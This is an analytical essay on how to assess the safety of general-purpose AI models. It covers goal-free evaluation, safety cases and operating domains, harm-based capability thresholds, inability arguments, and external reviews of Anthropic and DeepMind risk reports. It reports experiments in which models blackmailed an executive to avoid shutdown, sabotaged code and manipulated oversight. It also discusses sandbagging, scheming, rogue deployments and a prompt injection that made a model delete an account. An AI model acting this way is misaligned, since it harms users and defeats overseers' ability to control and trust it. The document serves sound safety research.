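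Scriven accepted that goals matter in evaluating a proposal, which has no effects yet. He wrote that goals are "for guiding action; for planning and managing". An unreleased model has no effects yet either, so it may seem that its assessors also need a declared purpose.

I think this conclusion would be too quick.

Stated goals help evaluators judge a proposal because the people who state them will mostly carry them out. A school that proposes to raise reading scores will choose the books, train the teachers and set the timetable, so its aims are good evidence of what it will do. The developer of a general-purpose model has much less control over how the model is used, so its statement that the model is meant to be a helpful assistant is little evidence of what fraudsters will ask for.

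Assessors must forecast how people will use the model, but they can base the forecast on the record of earlier models or on what is known about how fraudsters work, as well as on what the developer declares. For the hospital's system for drafting discharge letters, the declared purpose is a much better guide, because the hospital decides who uses it and for what.

Once people are using a model, evaluators can look for its effects much as they would with a reading programme. A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it to a few thousand customers and checking for effects before releasing it to everyone. Staged release helps least when a harm is rare, like the disease in the vaccine example, or when the release is irreversible. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone can use to run the model, cannot recall them when an evaluator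 finds a problem.

### What a toaster tester knows

According to Youker, the consumer product testers who inspired goal-free evaluation set their own criteria and standards without asking the designers what they were trying to do. But the testers still knew what each product was for. A good toaster, for example, browns bread evenly, takes slices of different thickness and does not catch fire. A tester can ignore the designer's wish to make the toaster beautiful, but can't test it properly without knowing that it is for making toast.

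In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach explains why calling something good depends on what kind of thing it is. He distinguishes *predicative* adjectives, such as "red", from *attributive* ones, such as "good". "This is a red car" splits into two claims, that it is red and that it is a car. Someone who sees a distant red object can learn from a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes that it is a car, and conclude that it is a red car. "This is a good car" does not split this way, because nobody could establish it by learning from one person that the thing is good and from another that it is a car. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach concludes that nothing is just good or bad, and that a thing can only be a good or bad thing of some kind.

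One of Geach's examples is the hygrometer, which measures humidity. Someone who does not know what hygrometers are for cannot say what makes a good one and, in his view, does not really know what the word means. He thinks some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", are too empty to provide any standard of goodness.

"General-purpose model" is slightly more informative than "thing", since a model that could only play chess would be a bad general-purpose model. But the phrase does not specify which tasks a good one should do well, or which mistakes matter most. This is a problem for Scriven too, who holds that people learn what makes a good X separately for each kind of X. In the goal-free studies, evaluators could always tell something about a product's purpose from the noun that described it. Even an evaluator who has never seen the publisher's brochure knows that a reading programme is supposed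 to help people read. Without the maker's declared purpose, an evaluator of a general-purpose model has very little to go on.

One solution is to use more specific nouns and ask whether a model is a good translator, tutor or programmer, even if its developer declared none of those uses. The noun can also name something undesirable. Geach notes that he can call a man a good burglar without commending him, and a tester who says a model is good at breaking into computers means it as a warning.

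However, a system that is good under one noun is not necessarily good under another. Geach points out that a tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke is not necessarily a good human act. Similarly, an AI system that is a good translator is not necessarily a good AI system. Evaluators also have to choose which nouns to test, and a general-purpose model could be tested under thousands.

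Another solution is to deny that all badness depends on the kind of thing. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, objects that a missile can be a very good missile and still be bad. But Geach's own view may be enough for evaluating safety. If a toaster electrocutes its owner, the death is just as bad as if a lamp had caused it, because of what happened to the person. Geach says that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, although he thinks it senseless to ask whether it was a bad event. An evaluator can therefore take criteria from what is bad for people, without deciding what kind of thing the model is.

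Scanlon (2023) proposes in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons* that "good of a kind" and "good for" both refer to sets of reasons that make up a point of view. If so, evaluators who cannot judge a system as good of its kind can still say whose point of view they are judging from, such as that of someone a fraudster might target.

Evaluating without a specified purpose works better for choosing criteria than for setting standards. Injuries count against both a chainsaw and a toy, but people accept more risk from a chainsaw because they need to cut wood. How much risk is acceptable seems to depend partly on the benefit, which varies from one use of a general-purpose model to the next.

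### Whose needs count

Scriven replaced goals with the needs of the people affected. He writes that what matters about a programme's effects is "what they mean to those you affected". To apply this, an evaluator must first find out who those people are. BetterEvaluation's *Identifying evaluative criteria*, which outlines a textbook chapter on needs assessment, includes a step for identifying "consumers or impactees". An *impactee* is anyone affected by the thing being evaluated, including people it was never meant to serve.

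Finding the people affected by a small programme is fairly easy. In four of Youker's twelve cases, the evaluators tried to collect data from everyone affected because the groups were easy to identify. But more than a billion people use AI, and it also affects people who don't use it, such as those who receive a fraudulent email or appear in a faked video.

Conflicting needs are a harder problem for an evaluator than large numbers of users, who can be sampled. A nurse who asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous needs a direct answer. Someone in a crisis who asks the same question in the same words may need to be steered towards help. An evaluator could understand both needs perfectly and still not know which answer to rate higher. Scriven's *Key Evaluation Checklist* instructs evaluators to identify and weight the values relevant to "this evaluand in these circumstances".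 A general-purpose model is used in so many circumstances that no single weighting is likely to suit them all.

Evaluators can also easily leave out people who are affected but are not users. In the camp study, the trainers taught the staff who looked after the campers, and the campers were the ones at risk if someone moved them badly. Youker and colleagues asked only the trainers which report was more useful, and acknowledge that they did not consult the campers or their families. An AI developer that learned about needs only from its customers would make a similar omission. Customers' ratings of a chatbot's answers also show what they want, which may differ from what they need.

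Needs are most useful as a standard when nearly everyone shares them. People need to be safe from poisoning and from fraud that takes their savings, and an evaluator can rely on this without knowing which of a billion users, or which of their neighbours, would be harmed. The evaluator can also start from an effect and then look for the people it reaches, as an inspector who finds a chemical in a river asks who drinks the water. This includes people who are not users, but only if the evaluator has thought of the effect.

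People's needs give much less guidance on how frank or cautious a model should be, because people need different things from it. A survey could show how common each need is, but someone would still have to decide which should come first. A reading programme's declared purpose at least records such a decision, whether or not it was a good one.

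## The argument that safety cannot be assessed without a stated use

Several engineers, lawyers and computer scientists think the safety of a general-purpose model cannot be properly assessed, because nobody has decided whose needs it should put first or where people will use it. They argue that the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, so its safety can be assessed only for a stated use. Much of their case comes from safety engineering, a discipline that began around 1950 with space flight and weapons and now covers aircraft, power stations and cars.

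### Operating environments in safety engineering

In many industries, engineers who want to run a dangerous system must first write a *safety case*, a practice Britain introduced for nuclear power in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

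*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses a humanoid robot to show why the definition includes the environment. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can exert and take great care over its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer who did not know where the robot would be used could not identify the people at risk or the hazards they faced.

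Makers of self-driving cars write these conditions down as an *operational design domain*, which lists the roads, speeds and weather in which the car should be able to drive safely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to systems built on language models. In its example, a robot may be physically able to get through a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. If the robot goes anyway, it has left its domain, and every safety guarantee that depended on the domain no longer holds, even if the robot steers well.

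Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, extended the argument to general-purpose models in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She argued that such models have so many applications that evaluating their risk is "intractable" unless somebody first defines an operating envelope. She proposed that developers and auditors write an operational design domain for a general model and look for hazards within it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West add a comparison with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle. They argue that, for the same reason, a model's score on puzzles is poor evidence that it can help a military commander choose targets.

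These engineers insist on a stated use, which resembles Tyler's position more than Scriven's, but they do not judge a system by whether it achieves its purpose. Khlaaf complains that AI developers treat a system as safe when it does what they intended, although the intention may itself be harmful. In her example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn, which is part of its job. It could do this every time and still cause crashes, so a separate safety requirement is that it never crosses a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than a set amount.

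The engineer therefore needs the stated use mainly to learn who will be near the car and in what conditions. Scriven could have accepted this, since he withheld only a programme's aims from his evaluators.

A stated use also helps in deciding what failure rate is acceptable. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers in older industries may allow one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, while attempts to trick AI models into ignoring their safeguards have succeeded tens of per cent of the time. They add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context, although it looks far too high. Tricking a chatbot into swearing does little harm, but tricking a hospital's system into changing a prescription could kill someone.

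Some safety standards do not refer to a use. Khlaaf and Myers West describe how the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. A society could adopt that limit for any technology, but to check whether a system meets it, an engineer has to know how many people the system will endanger and how often.

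Engineers do sometimes analyse a component without knowing its use. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". A member of McDermid's team advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one at every wheel, one at each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or one or two to drive only the rear wheels. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, but it was possible because the engineers could list the arrangements. Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model, which is the difficulty Khlaaf has in mind.

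### Reliability and the curse of flexibility

Dobbe's description of safe general-purpose AI as an oxymoron draws on the same tradition, particularly the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson warns against confusing safety with reliability. A component can be reliable on its own, but safety is a property of the whole system, because accidents often result from how reliable components interact with each other and with people.

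A low error rate is neither enough for safety nor necessary for it, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* gives an example of each point. An accurate facial recognition system does more harm than a poor one if its owner wants to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying is still safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that engineers must begin with what would be unsafe in the whole system and work down to what they require of the model. They cannot do this if nobody has described the whole system.

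Dobbe also borrows Leveson's idea of the *curse of flexibility*. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such limit, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should and should not do. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case.

This is a good argument for assessing systems instead of models, but a weaker one for requiring a declared purpose. An assessor can study the whole of ChatGPT, including its filters and its users, even though OpenAI has not limited it to one use. Dobbe's conclusion is milder than the word "oxymoron" suggests. Dobbe answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, and advises people doing safety-critical work to consider simpler models.

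### What evaluators lose without a task

A legal version of the argument focuses more closely on the evaluation itself. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) write that regulators came to expect evaluations of AI built for one task to be targeted, well scoped and reproducible.

Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. An evaluator holds back the records of some past borrowers, runs the model on them and counts how many predictions were right. The evaluation has a target, because the bank built the model to predict repayment. It has a clear scope, because the model will only receive loan applications. A second evaluator who uses the same records and the same measure of accuracy will get the same result.

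Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model lacks all three. Its developer trained it to predict missing words, and hardly anyone wants to know how well it does that. Evaluators therefore test a broad ability such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice questions. The link between the scores and real work is often "quite tenuous". Evaluators also can't set a scope, because users may type anything. Results from one setting are hard to apply to another, because companies adapt a model with further training and their own instructions, and it may then behave quite differently on what looks like the same task.

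The first two losses are real. An evaluator without a target has to find criteria elsewhere, and nobody can draw a representative sample of inputs without a scope. The claim about reproducibility seems weaker. Two laboratories that put the same questions to the same model with the same settings should get similar scores, whatever the model is for. They cannot reproduce its behavior under settings a customer has not yet chosen, but that is because the scope is missing.

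Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluating a model alone falls into a *framing trap*, which means studying a technology without the people and institutions around it. They criticise a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. They think such an assessment may misjudge where harm arises because it leaves out how people and organisations use the model.

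Yet they would accept rules aimed at the technology itself if rules aimed at its uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. Their examples include help with biological weapons and fake sexual images of real people. To apply these conditions, a regulator would presumably have to find out whether a given model contributes to the harm, and so would need at least one kind of assessment that does not start from a declared use.

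### "AI safety is not a model property"

The slogan of this debate comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, people must specify a context before they can ask a meaningful question about AI safety.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which isn't part of the model's input, and not from anything in the wording. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to stop it from writing emails altogether.

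Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased reluctance to take vaccines 50 times as much as false information did, so a model that never wrote anything false could still have contributed to that reluctance.

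The essay is about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They think it makes sense to study the model when the concern is that people rely too heavily on its legal or medical advice. They also exempt material that is wrong however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They still defended developers who block all nude images, because users lose much less from such a ban than from a ban on emails. This defence depends on the value of the innocent uses. An assessor could estimate that value without the developer stating a purpose, but would need some idea of what people do with the model.

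In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that information about pathogens was already online and that other steps in making a weapon were harder. That factual premise of their essay is less reassuring now, because the companies tested their models in 2025 and could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The essay's point about ordinary questions still holds, because a model that gives more help with biology gives it to honest and dishonest users alike.

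Narayanan and Kapoor still want developers to test their models. They want *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, to give early warning of what real attackers can now do, so that others can build defences such as better email scanners. This testing does not require a stated use for the model.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This reply is about where to take precautions, not what an assessor can know. A developer may sensibly train a model to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas without knowing how safe the finished product will be. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some training of this kind is worthwhile, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

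### Harm that no user asked for

In the phishing example, a criminal has a harmful plan and the model has no information about it. AI agents can cause harm even when nobody has a harmful plan. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as email, files and web browsers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, disputes the assumption that AI will remain a "mere tool" that does what people direct it to do. An argument based on misuse depends on much the same assumption. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) has a separate category for harmful actions that models take "on their own initiative, without human instigation", such as sabotaging research or copying their own weights out of the company. An assessor who considered only what users intended would miss these actions.

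*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) tested agents on tasks that included seemingly innocent requests. Depending on the model, the agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of these. One agent wrote a secret access key into a company's code, apparently because that was the quickest way to finish the job. The tasks came from a safety test, so the figures are not rates for everyday work, and newer models may do better. But the harm in these cases cannot be blamed on a malicious user.

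Another experiment, described in *The Perilous State of Frontier AI*, gives some support to both sides. In 2025, researchers gave leading models access to a fictional company's email, and the models chose to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later reduced the rate of blackmail to zero in 50,000 simulations, but warned that the fix might not carry over to other situations. In a 2026 follow-up, the same models secretly altered code, assisted fraud and manipulated oversight in new settings. No user had asked for blackmail, and the bad behaviour was not confined to one use, so it seems to come from the models themselves. But success in one setting did not reliably predict success in another, as those who insist on context would expect.

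*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) describes a model that its developers had trained to resist malicious instructions. Someone hid a request in a document that the model retrieved, asking it to delete a user's account as part of a routine test. The model had refused before this training, but afterwards it obeyed in 78% of such attacks, because the request contained none of the words it had learned to treat as dangerous. The paper proposes checking every action against a set of permissions outside the model and following *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access that its job requires.

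An assessor needs to know what an agent has access to, because an agent that can't send email can't carry out blackmail by email. Access is easier to specify than everything people might use the agent for. Least privilege, which means granting only the access a job requires, does depend on knowing the job. But the user can state the purpose of each task as it comes up, so the developer does not have to declare it before release.

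### The disagreement as a formula

A simple formula helps to show where the two sides part. Let *m* be a model or system and *u* one of its possible uses. The *use distribution* p(u) is the share of all use that each *u* accounts for, so the shares add up to one. Let h(m,u) be the harm to expect, on average, when someone puts *m* to use *u*. The expected harm is then

R(m) = Σ p(u) · h(m,u)

with the sum taken over every use. This gives the average harm per use, which an assessor would multiply by the number of uses to get a total. It fits the definition of risk that Feakins and colleagues take from safety engineering, since h already combines the probability and severity of harm within each use.

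In these terms, marketing and phishing are different uses in which the model receives the same request and writes the same email. The value of h is low for marketing and high for phishing. No test of the email can show how much harm the model will do overall, because that depends on how many of the people asking are criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument, and it seems correct for harms of this kind.

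A declared use leaves fewer terms in the sum. If a hospital will use a system only to draft discharge letters, p is zero for every other use, and the assessor can examine h closely for the few that remain. Khlaaf's operating envelope likewise limits the uses an assessor must consider for a general-purpose model.

Without a declared use, an assessor has three options. They can find the worst use, which sets an upper limit on R because R is a weighted average and cannot exceed the largest value of h. They can estimate p by observing what people do with the model. Or they can look for harms that barely vary from one use to another.

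It is possible to say how far ignorance of p matters in that last case. Suppose that two assessors agree about h but hold different views of how people will use the model, p and q. If h differs by at most *d* between any two uses, their estimates of R cannot differ by more than

d × ½ Σ |p(u) − q(u)|

The second factor is zero if they agree completely about the uses and one if they expect entirely different uses, so their estimates differ by at most *d*. When *d* is small, their estimates are close whatever uses each expects.

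Much of the dispute is therefore about how strongly h depends on the use. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, records a consensus that the harm from an unsafe action depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory, but may cause a fall in the home of someone who needs help moving around. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, accept that what counts as good behaviour often depends on context and preference, but think that developers should also impose hard limits on what a model may do. Such limits make most sense for behaviour that is harmful almost everywhere. Those who worry about agents acting on their own initiative believe that there is a good deal of such behaviour, while Dobbe and Khlaaf expect that an assessor can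 call little behaviour unsafe without first describing the surroundings.

The argument also assumes that a system will be used as declared, which is disputed. A declared use helps an assessor only to the extent that somebody enforces it. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models told to serve one purpose would refuse requests outside it, including requests disguised to look relevant. According to its subtitle, models enter the wrong chat "almost always". If a chatbot declared to be for customer service will also write essays, p is not zero for essays. A car can monitor its surroundings and stop when it leaves its domain, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no comparable way to hold users to the declared purpose.

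Khlaaf also assumes that somebody has to define the operating envelope before the assessment starts. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving a system's operational design domain entirely from data, for fields including aviation. If this works, even safety engineers could sometimes learn the operating conditions without anyone declaring them first. The method would be much harder to apply to a chatbot, whose users keep finding new uses for it, and it requires data that may not exist before release.

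Some specialists in safety cases have started from a harm rather than a use. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for arguing that a model is safe because tests just before release found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a lack of crashes during testing would not be enough. But their own sample safety case for an advanced AI system names no use. It starts from the claim that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, then considers two hazards, that a model conceals its real aims and that it helps people make weapons of mass destruction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise applies Leveson's methods to the loss of human control over AI, a harm that could arise in many uses. Neither work shows that any actual model is safe, but both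 suggest that the engineering tradition is less committed to a declared use than those within it who criticise general-purpose AI imply.

Feakins and colleagues also identify a case in which the formula fails. If human extinction counts as infinite harm, then R is infinite for every system with any chance of causing it, and the assessor cannot use R to distinguish a reckless release from a careful one. They turn to a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, whoever is responsible for a system keeps reducing the risk until the next precaution would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the improvement. For an AI model, the next precaution might be to refuse all questions about viruses. To judge whether that sacrifice is disproportionate, someone has to know how much virologists, doctors and students rely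 on the answers.

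## Assessments that start from a harm instead of a use

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models assess severe risks without waiting for a declared use. They pick a harm that nearly everyone wants to prevent, work out how a model could contribute to it, and test whether the model can. If they consider the people a precaution would disadvantage, such as virologists and students, they do so later.

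### From a harm to a threshold

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, set out the method while European lawmakers were drafting special rules for "high-risk" applications of AI. They pointed out that a model with dangerous enough abilities could do great harm even in an application that looked safe. Their rule of thumb is therefore that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous, whatever its application, if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

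That assumption takes the place of a declared use. An assessor who follows the rule assumes that at least one user is a criminal, so they do not need to estimate how many are.

Suppose a developer wants to prevent a power cut that lasts for weeks in a large city. It needs a *threat model*, which describes who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and with what help from the AI model. For example, a criminal gang with no specialists might break into the electricity company's office network, move from there to the computers that run the grid, and stay unnoticed long enough to do lasting damage. The developer identifies the steps where the gang would need help, builds a mock network, and measures how far the AI model gets. It then compares the result with a *threshold*, a level of ability chosen beforehand, such as getting through the whole mock network without an expert's help.

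Suppose an assessment starts from the possibility that a gang could use a model to cause a power cut. The criteria come from the power cut and the steps towards it, and the standard is a threshold. Neither comes from the developer's plans for the model. But whoever sets the threshold has to decide what the gang could already do without the model, so the standard includes assumptions about the user even though nobody has declared a use.

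Shevlane and colleagues had in mind harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They listed nine kinds of dangerous ability, including attacking computers, deceiving people and acquiring weapons. They left out many generally useful abilities, such as understanding text and browsing the web, although these might also help an attacker. Every capable model would fail a test for such abilities, so the test would be of little use as a warning. The list therefore does not cover harm that people can do with ordinary abilities, like the phishing emails that worried Narayanan and Kapoor.

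*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that all the leading AI companies have since published safety frameworks with capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI that does AI research, and misalignment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company also sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below one of these, the company assumes that any model it builds before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level.

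Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic makes eight claims in its argument about misalignment. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or abilities to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic treats use inside the company separately from use by customers, and considers customers' use less likely to lead to catastrophe. The assessment therefore starts from a harm but still makes a broad distinction between uses.

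Anthropic also announced new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. It may have had good reasons, since a threshold written before such models existed can measure the wrong thing. Still, King's warning about shifting standards applies when a company changes its own thresholds.

A company that crosses a threshold also has to decide how to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of its risk policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

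### If the model cannot do it

Suppose the model never gets into the mock network, even though the testers gave it suitable tools, tried many ways of asking, and trained it further on similar tasks. If the gang's plan depends on that step, the model cannot carry out the plan for them, whether they pose as students or reach the model through a homework app. In an *inability argument* like this one, an assessor concludes that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do what the harm requires. The conclusion covers every use that relies on the step, however common, because the model adds nothing to the expected harm through that step. An assessor can therefore learn a great deal without a declared use.

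The model's failure at a step can rule out the harm only if the harm requires that step. If an angry employee sells the gang a password, nobody needs to break into the office network, so the model's failure to break in rules out only that route.

The testers must also have seen the best the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers. Anyone who tested it in the first month would have underrated it. A more recent worry is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Testers can try to detect this, but they cannot assume that a low score means a weak model.

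Assessment is also difficult because people and models can make up for each other's weaknesses. Shevlane and colleagues note that users, hired workers or other AI systems may supply an ability that a model lacks. A model that gets halfway through the mock network may leave the gang stuck but give a team with one experienced engineer the help it was missing. A claim that a model cannot do a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is using the model. Testers can pair the model with experts, but they also need a second group of experts working without it, because the experts might have succeeded anyway.

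The conclusion also goes out of date. An aircraft maker can keep the design that the regulator approved, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often build products on models that other firms maintain and may change without the product owner's control.

### If the model can do it

If a model gets through the mock network, the gang's plan might work. The assessor then has to find out what the test did not measure: how many such gangs exist, whether they would have found another way in, how well real electricity companies defend themselves, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop the gang from getting the model's help. If the model had failed, the assessor could have skipped these questions.

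Anthropic's experience shows how much these assessments can depend on a safeguard. The company runs automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An assessor had to know which conversations the filters covered to find this gap, because testing the model could not reveal it.

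A model can cross a threshold and still pose a low risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. METR also thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Crossing such a threshold means that an ability deserves closer attention, but somebody still has to estimate the harm.

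### The argument weakens as models improve

METR's work over about a year shows that assessors are finding it harder to rely on a model's inability to cause harm. In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage (METR, 2025). The reviewers thought Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways that Anthropic's tests would miss, but they considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

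By March 2026, assessments that start from a harm were also relying on evidence from use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, states that the reviewers would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. That evidence is sensible, but it comes too late for anyone deciding whether to release the model.

When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated on them. METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement also drew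 on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic, so it did not rest simply on the model having failed a test.

METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own on Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic's own tests were also limited, because the best of them had *saturated*, meaning that the models scored too near the top for the tests to show where their abilities ended. This made Anthropic less confident in its rating of the risk from automated research, though it kept the rating at "low".

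METR's October 2026 review bears most directly on the inability argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

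This was a fairly light review of a single document, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it asked for no redactions. Even so, the finding is awkward for the company because the main support for the low rating is a limit on its models' abilities, and its business is to build more capable models. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its own assessment is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

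When assessors can no longer rule out a harm by showing that models are incapable of it, they need to know more about how people use and supervise the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, started from the harm of *rogue deployments*, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. To judge whether this could happen at each company, the assessors needed unpublished information about the company's internal use and monitoring. In a later summary, METR (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

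### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the clearest published inability arguments. It addresses harm from *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have *situational awareness*, which roughly means an understanding of what it is and where it is running. Based on tests, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

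Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case. They praise its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, and call it more explicit than most public justifications of this kind. But they could not work out exactly what DeepMind was claiming to be safe. "The AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the model with memory, tools and filters. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Gmail. The case left out which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, and who would supervise them.

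The evaluation also lacked a stated purpose, so Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The case did not define severe harm either, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind had little contact with the reviewers and may have settled some of these matters internally, but outsiders could not check the argument without that information.

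The gaps matter because the inability argument depends on which abilities a harm requires, and those abilities vary with the model's access. A model with no access to Google's products might need great stealth to do severe damage. A model that could change software on millions of phones might need only one bad change that an ordinary reviewer missed.

Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents to show that severe harm does not require such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that neither accident involved a schemer,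 but a schemer could make a change that looked accidental. The reviewers seem right that access mattered more than stealth in both cases.

They judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model did poorly on tasks like DeepMind's, but only weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They also noted that the developer is trying to improve some of these abilities because they make a model more useful.

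### Starting from losses

Mylius found that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic procedure for identifying hazards. He proposes *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a more systematic method that starts from harm and that safety engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence.

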